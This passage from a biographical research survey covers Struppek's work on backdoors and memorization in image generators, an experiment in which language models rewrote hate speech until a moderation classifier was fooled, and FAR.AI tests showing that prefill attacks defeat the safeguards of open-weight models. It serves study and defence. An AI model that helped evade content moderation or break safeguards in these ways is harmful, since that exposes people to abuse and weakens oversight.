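Struppek and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a scan for non-Latin characters would catch homoglyphs but probably miss triggers such as emojis and acronyms. They expected monitoring the network's internal activity to be more promising, and several later detectors do this. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a detector that uses attention maps, which record how words influence regions of the picture. On average across five attack scenarios, it rated a prompt with a trigger as more suspicious than a clean one about 88 percent of the time. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) describes a test that changes the strength of the cross-attention and measures how the network responds.

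How well a detector works depends on the attack. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier detectors on both variants of Rickrolling. When T2IShield, which also uses attention maps, flagged a prompt, it was right 74 percent of the time on the variant that replaces the whole prompt but only 40 percent on the variant that adds an attribute. Another detector, GrainPS, was right 99 percent of the time on the first variant.

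These tools need access to the model's internals, which customers of an online service don't have. Li and colleagues therefore built a detector that uses only prompts and pictures. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists those in the picture. If the prompt mentions a dog and the picture shows a cat, the detector flags both as suspicious. It then removes unrelated objects from the prompt, generates more pictures and checks whether the mismatch persists. An ordinary mistake usually disappears when the prompt changes, but a backdoor keeps producing the cat. Li and colleagues found the method accurate across a wide range of attacks, though it must generate several extra pictures for each prompt it checks.

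All of these detectors examine prompts or pictures while the generator is in use, so they can expose a backdoor only after someone has used the trigger. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) studies backdoors in newer generators that produce a picture piece by piece, and it also concludes that filtering prompts will probably not be enough. Its triggers include common words, which look normal in a prompt.

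It would be better to check a downloaded file before using it, but almost any token could be the trigger. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks LoRAs, small add-on files that customise an image generator. It measures how strongly a LoRA reacts to every token in the vocabulary, so the user doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. But it was built for add-ons, and the Rickrolling attack replaces the whole text encoder.

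### Finding the neurons behind a memorized picture

For some prompts, Stable Diffusion reproduces a training image almost exactly, whatever the random seed, which is a problem if the image is private or copyrighted. Developers can filter such prompts, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the filter off. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for this memorization so that developers could disable them before publishing a model.

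The researchers first needed a quick way to tell whether a prompt was memorized. Their score uses only the first denoising step. For each of ten seeds, they subtract the starting noise from the network's first noise prediction, then compare the results using SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images are. With a memorized prompt, the results look alike because the network moves toward the same picture from the first step. Struppek's defence slides show a score of 0.91 for a memorized prompt and 0.32 for another prompt. The researchers set the threshold at 0.428, one standard deviation above the average for ordinary prompts.

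The search has two stages. The first looks for neurons in the cross-attention layers that are unusually active on the memorized prompt. For each neuron it computes

z = (a − μ) / σ,

where a is the neuron's activity on this prompt, and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation on ordinary prompts. The program switches off all neurons with z above 5 or below −5 and computes the similarity score again. If the score is still too high, it lowers the limit by 0.25 and adds the most active neurons of each layer, and repeats this until the score falls below the threshold.

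This first set contains many neurons that are unrelated to the memorized picture. In the second stage, the program switches the neurons back on, first one layer at a time and then individually. If the score stays low with a neuron back on, the program drops that neuron from the set. For pictures that the generator copied exactly, this reduced the median set size from 26.5 neurons to 4.

Two-thirds of the exact copies depended on five or fewer neurons, and 28 depended on one. The same neuron was often involved in several pictures, and two neurons accounted for 17 percent of the prompts that led to exact copies. Switching off the neurons for each prompt reduced the median similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. The pictures still matched their prompts, and general image quality did not noticeably decline even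 with 750 neurons disabled. The method worked less well for prompts that reproduce only part of a training picture, such as its layout. About a third of these involved 50 or more neurons, and in rare cases the copying continued.

Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded that developers could remove these neurons permanently and publish the model without further safeguards against memorization. They also noted that the neurons only trigger the copying, which other parts of the network carry out. This left open whether the picture itself was still in the model.

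### Why switching off neurons is not enough

*Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) showed that the training picture is still in the network after the neurons found by NeMo are disabled. Struppek was one of the three joint lead authors and did most of his work on the paper before leaving Darmstadt. After disabling the neurons, the researchers adjusted the embedding directly instead of typing a prompt. They made 50 small changes to it, each intended to make the network better at reconstructing the training picture, and kept the network's parameters fixed. They ran the same test on Wanda, a method that removes individual connections instead of whole neurons.

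The table shows the share of pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could still copy closely in at least one of ten attempts.

| Model and pictures | With the original prompt | With an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized pictures, unchanged model | 98% | not reported |
| Memorized pictures, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorized pictures, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Other training pictures, unchanged model | 0% | 0% |

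Enough adjustment can make the model draw any picture, but the last row shows that this takes more than 500 steps. By comparison, a single step after NeMo was enough to bring back 73 percent of the memorized pictures. An attacker must already have the picture to find the embedding, so the test proves that the model still contains it but does not provide a way to steal unknown pictures.

NeMo's practical finding therefore holds for the original prompts, where disabling a few neurons prevents most copying. What fails is the claim that these neurons are where the model stores the picture, and with it the promise of a permanent fix. Kowalczuk and colleagues give three further reasons to doubt that memorization has a fixed location:

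- They started from 100 random embeddings for one memorized picture, and all 100 led to a close copy after 50 steps. The final embeddings were still scattered widely, so the trigger is not confined to the neighbourhood of the original prompt.
- Embeddings that produced the same picture caused very different activity inside the network. They differed about as much as prompts for entirely different memorized pictures.
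- NeMo and Wanda selected different neurons or connections depending on which embedding the researchers used. In the first layer, where NeMo finds most of its neurons, the overlap was only about 60 percent, similar to the overlap between different pictures.

Removing more did not solve the problem. NeMo still failed when the researchers repeated the search with each new embedding. Wanda succeeded when they removed 10 percent instead of 1 percent of the connections in the layers it targets, but the generator's pictures became much worse.

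To fix this, they retrain the whole diffusion model. They first generate substitutes for each memorized picture that are similar in content and style but not copies. Then they repeatedly search for embeddings that bring the original back, and train the model to produce the substitutes in response. They mix in ordinary training pictures to preserve the model's general abilities. After five passes through the data, adjusted embeddings could recover only 2 percent of the memorized pictures, and image quality was slightly better than before. The researchers made the substitutes with a pruned model, so the older methods are still useful here.

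The retraining also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where 6 percent of the pictures could still be recovered, compared with 100 percent after NeMo. But developers can use it only for pictures they already know the model has memorized. The main test used the same kind of search as the training, so a different attack might still recover some pictures.

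## Doctorate, DFKI and the move to FAR.AI, 2024 to 2026

### Thesis, workshop and award

Struppek joined DFKI as a research scientist on 1 February 2024 and later became a senior research scientist there. According to the news list on his website, he submitted his doctoral thesis on 30 January 2025, defended it on 9 April and published it on 13 June. Kersting supervised the thesis, and Daniel Neider, a co-author of the image scanning study, co-supervised it.

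In the week of the defence, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted a workshop that Struppek co-organised, "The Impact of Memorization on Trustworthy Foundation Models". Foundation models are large general models that other developers adapt to particular tasks. The workshop took place on 19 July 2025 and followed up on the subject of *Finding NeMo*, his study of how image generators copy their training pictures.

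TU Darmstadt's IANUS Award honours theses from any discipline that deal with peace, security and social responsibility. Struppek shared first place in 2025 with the biologist Johanna Berger, and each received 500 euros. Struppek lists the award under 1 September 2025, but the ceremony was on 26 November, after he had moved to FAR.AI.

Image generators fit a prize in peace research because its topics include dual use, meaning technology that can serve both useful and harmful purposes. In its published reasons, the university mostly summarizes the thesis, which examines generative models both as tools of attack and as targets. It credits Struppek with technical solutions that make models more resistant to attack and manipulation.

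### Generative models as tools and as targets

Model inversion attacks on older systems such as face recognition rely on generative models, so progress in image generation can make an unchanged classifier less private. A developer who tested the classifier against an earlier year's attacks may have underestimated what it leaks.

In the second half, the generator itself is at risk from memorization, homoglyphs and backdoors. Struppek opened his defence talk by asking whether greater capability makes AI more reliable, and his examples suggest it does not. Later tests of negative label smoothing and *Finding NeMo* showed that the countermeasures have held up less well than the attacks.

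Struppek has also used generative models for defence. *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data* (2023), which he wrote with Martin Hentschel, Clifton Poth and others, addresses training sets that are too large to check by hand and may contain pictures planted to create a backdoor. The researchers had a diffusion model produce a variation of every picture, which tends to remove the trigger that activates the backdoor. They then trained a new classifier on the variations, guided by another network's outputs. The new classifier performed about as well as usual and resisted the triggers.

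### From images to language models

Struppek's first paper on large language models, *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2024), examined whether a language model could get past another AI system's safety checks. Most researchers at the time were studying how people could misuse or trick language models. Struppek and his colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the ICLR conference.

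The test used 643 Twitter posts containing hate speech against immigrants and women, and a classifier trained to detect such posts. The researchers told a language model to make small changes that would lower the classifier's score while leaving the text recognisable. The model received the new score after each attempt and tried again, up to 50 times, but had no access to the classifier's parameters. Scores averaged 0.79 at the start, and an attempt succeeded when the score fell below 0.5.

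They tried three open-weight models, first with no limit on the changes and then with at most ten single-character edits per step. To measure how much of a post survived, they used

similarity = 1 − d / (a + b),

where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the original into the new version, and a and b are the lengths of the two texts. The similarity figures are averages over the successful attempts.

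| Model | Success, no limit | Similarity, no limit | Success, ten edits per step | Similarity, ten edits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 85% | 70% | 90% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 91% | 78% | 77% | 86% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 97% | 50% | 45% | 86% |

OpenChat's 97 percent success rate is misleading. Two texts of equal length that differ in every character still have a similarity of 50 percent, so OpenChat's average similarity of 50 percent means that many of its successes were largely new texts. Struppek and colleagues found that it sometimes rewrote whole sentences and even reversed their meaning, in which case the classifier correctly accepted them. Mistral-7B's result is stronger evidence because it succeeded with about 70 percent of the posts and kept them close to the original.

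The experiment covered one classifier and one kind of text. GPT-4 and Llama 2 refused the task, though the researchers expected them to be just as capable without their safeguards. The researchers worried most that people with little technical knowledge, or bots acting on their own, could evade moderation on social media. They also suggested that developers could train better detectors on the altered texts, but did not test this.

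In 2024, Struppek also contributed to a guide with 31 authors on evaluating the social impact of generative AI, including text models. But most of his papers from the DFKI period are about images, and language models became his main subject only when he moved to FAR.AI.

### FAR.AI

Struppek started at FAR.AI on 1 November 2025. FAR.AI is an independent nonprofit founded in Berkeley, California, and its co-founder Adam Gleave is chief executive. In *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, the organisation describes its goal as closing the gap between safety research and its use in practice. Its own researchers develop and test safety methods, and it also gives grants, holds conferences, tests models for their developers before release and advises governments.

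FAR.AI announced a contract with the European Commission in *From Discovery to Deployment*, the newsletter in which it welcomed Struppek. FAR.AI and its partners, SaferAI and SecureBio, are to assess how general-purpose AI could increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The setting differs from a university lab because the people who commission the tests may act on the results.

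FAR.AI calls Struppek both a Research Scientist and a Member of Technical Staff, apparently for the same job. The second is the usual title for its researchers and engineers. Its staff list, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, still included him under that title in late November 2026. Struppek's page at TU Darmstadt is out of date and in August 2026 still described him as a doctoral student and a DFKI researcher.

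At FAR.AI, Struppek tests safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and found that the built-in safeguards of every one could fail. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused all direct requests for dangerous help but almost none once its safeguards were attacked.

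### Should developers publish their models?

These results raise the question of whether developers should publish powerful models. In *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) had already surveyed the dangers of models that anyone can download and concluded that developers should keep publishing them. They called such models open-source even if the training data remained secret.

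Their first argument against open release is that it helps attackers. Someone with a full copy of a model can prepare an attack in private and then use it on a company that runs the same model. Published parameters may also reveal private training data, even after the original has been taken down from the web, because traces of it remain in thousands of downloaded copies. Users are at risk too. Many developers don't publish their training data, so users can hardly check whether someone used it to plant a backdoor.

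However, open models also let outsiders find flaws that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. Researchers can test attacks and defences on current models instead of toy examples. A company can adapt an existing model with a small amount of its own data, which exposes fewer people's information than training from scratch. The privacy attacks can also help people enforce their rights over their data.

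Hintersdorf and colleagues "firmly believe that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks", particularly for large language models and image generators. This is a judgement, since they list the advantages and disadvantages but do not measure them against each other. One argument for it is that only a few organisations can afford to train such models, and if they published nothing, everyone else would depend on what they chose to reveal.

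Struppek's own work supports the argument about research, because he and his colleagues needed the parameters of CLIP and Stable Diffusion to trace the homoglyph bias to the text encoder and to search for the neurons behind a memorized picture. In the last part of his 2025 defence talk, he listed "Necessity for Open-Source Models" and "Realistic Goals for Trustworthy Machine Learning" among the main challenges for the field. His slide gives only the headings, but later attacks often weakened the defences he had studied, so by realistic goals he probably meant reducing risks rather than promising to remove them.

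The emphasis changed in 2026, when Struppek and colleagues called on developers to make stronger defences for open-weight models an urgent priority and to have robust safeguards in place before release. They also asked for careful evaluation of how developers release models, but did not ask developers to stop publishing them. They saw real progress in some newer models, though none withstood every attack.

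These positions are compatible if his support for open release always depended on managing the risks, and the 2023 paper did recommend security audits and responsible reporting of flaws. But it dealt mainly with harm to people who use a model or whose data the model contains. It hardly considered users who want a model's help to harm others, which is the danger he studies at FAR.AI. His earlier support for open release therefore doesn't settle whether a model that could help someone build a weapon should be released openly.

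The 2023 argument by Hintersdorf and colleagues that the community would find and fix problems together is also much weaker against this danger. Users will install a clean version of a model to get rid of a backdoor, but a person who wants harmful help has no reason to install a repair for weak safeguards. As Struppek and colleagues pointed out in the DeepSeek test, a developer cannot patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

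Keeping a model closed does not make it safe either. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared the safeguards of four leading closed models. Its testers found no general way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost over $14,000. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was under $300. FAR.AI argued that the developers with weaker safeguards could catch up by adopting defences that others already use.

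The comparison supports both sides. It shows that outsiders can test a model's safeguards without access to its parameters, so such testing does not require open release, although research on a model's inner workings usually does. It also shows that closed models can be badly protected, but unlike with open models, their developers can still add filters and monitoring on their own servers, where users cannot switch them off.

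The call for stronger built-in safeguards has a similar limit, since the owner of a copy can retrain the model to remove them. Better safeguards would make misuse harder and stop people with little skill or patience, without guaranteeing safety. A more lasting approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave strongly favoured filtering such material out of the training data. A model that was never trained on this material has less of it to output when its safeguards fail, though an attacker might still train the model on what is missing.

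*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) examines language models whose developers release the training data and details of the training process as well as the parameters. Open data would allow the checks for tampering that Hintersdorf and colleagues found missing, but it would also let anyone search for private or copyrighted material, which could lead to lawsuits. Details of the training process may also make attacks more successful. The paper finds no simple rule for what to publish and suggests that releasing only the parameters may sometimes be best.

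The case for releasing a model openly therefore depends largely on what the model can do. The image generators Struppek studied in Darmstadt had large research benefits, and their main dangers were leaks, bias and tampering, so the 2023 judgement is easy to defend for them. It is harder to defend for a language model that can give detailed help with a chemical or biological attack, because its developer cannot recall it after release. In 2026 Struppek and colleagues noted that open-weight models were still less capable than the best closed ones, but that the gap might narrow. They did not specify how capable a model would have to be before its developer should withhold it.
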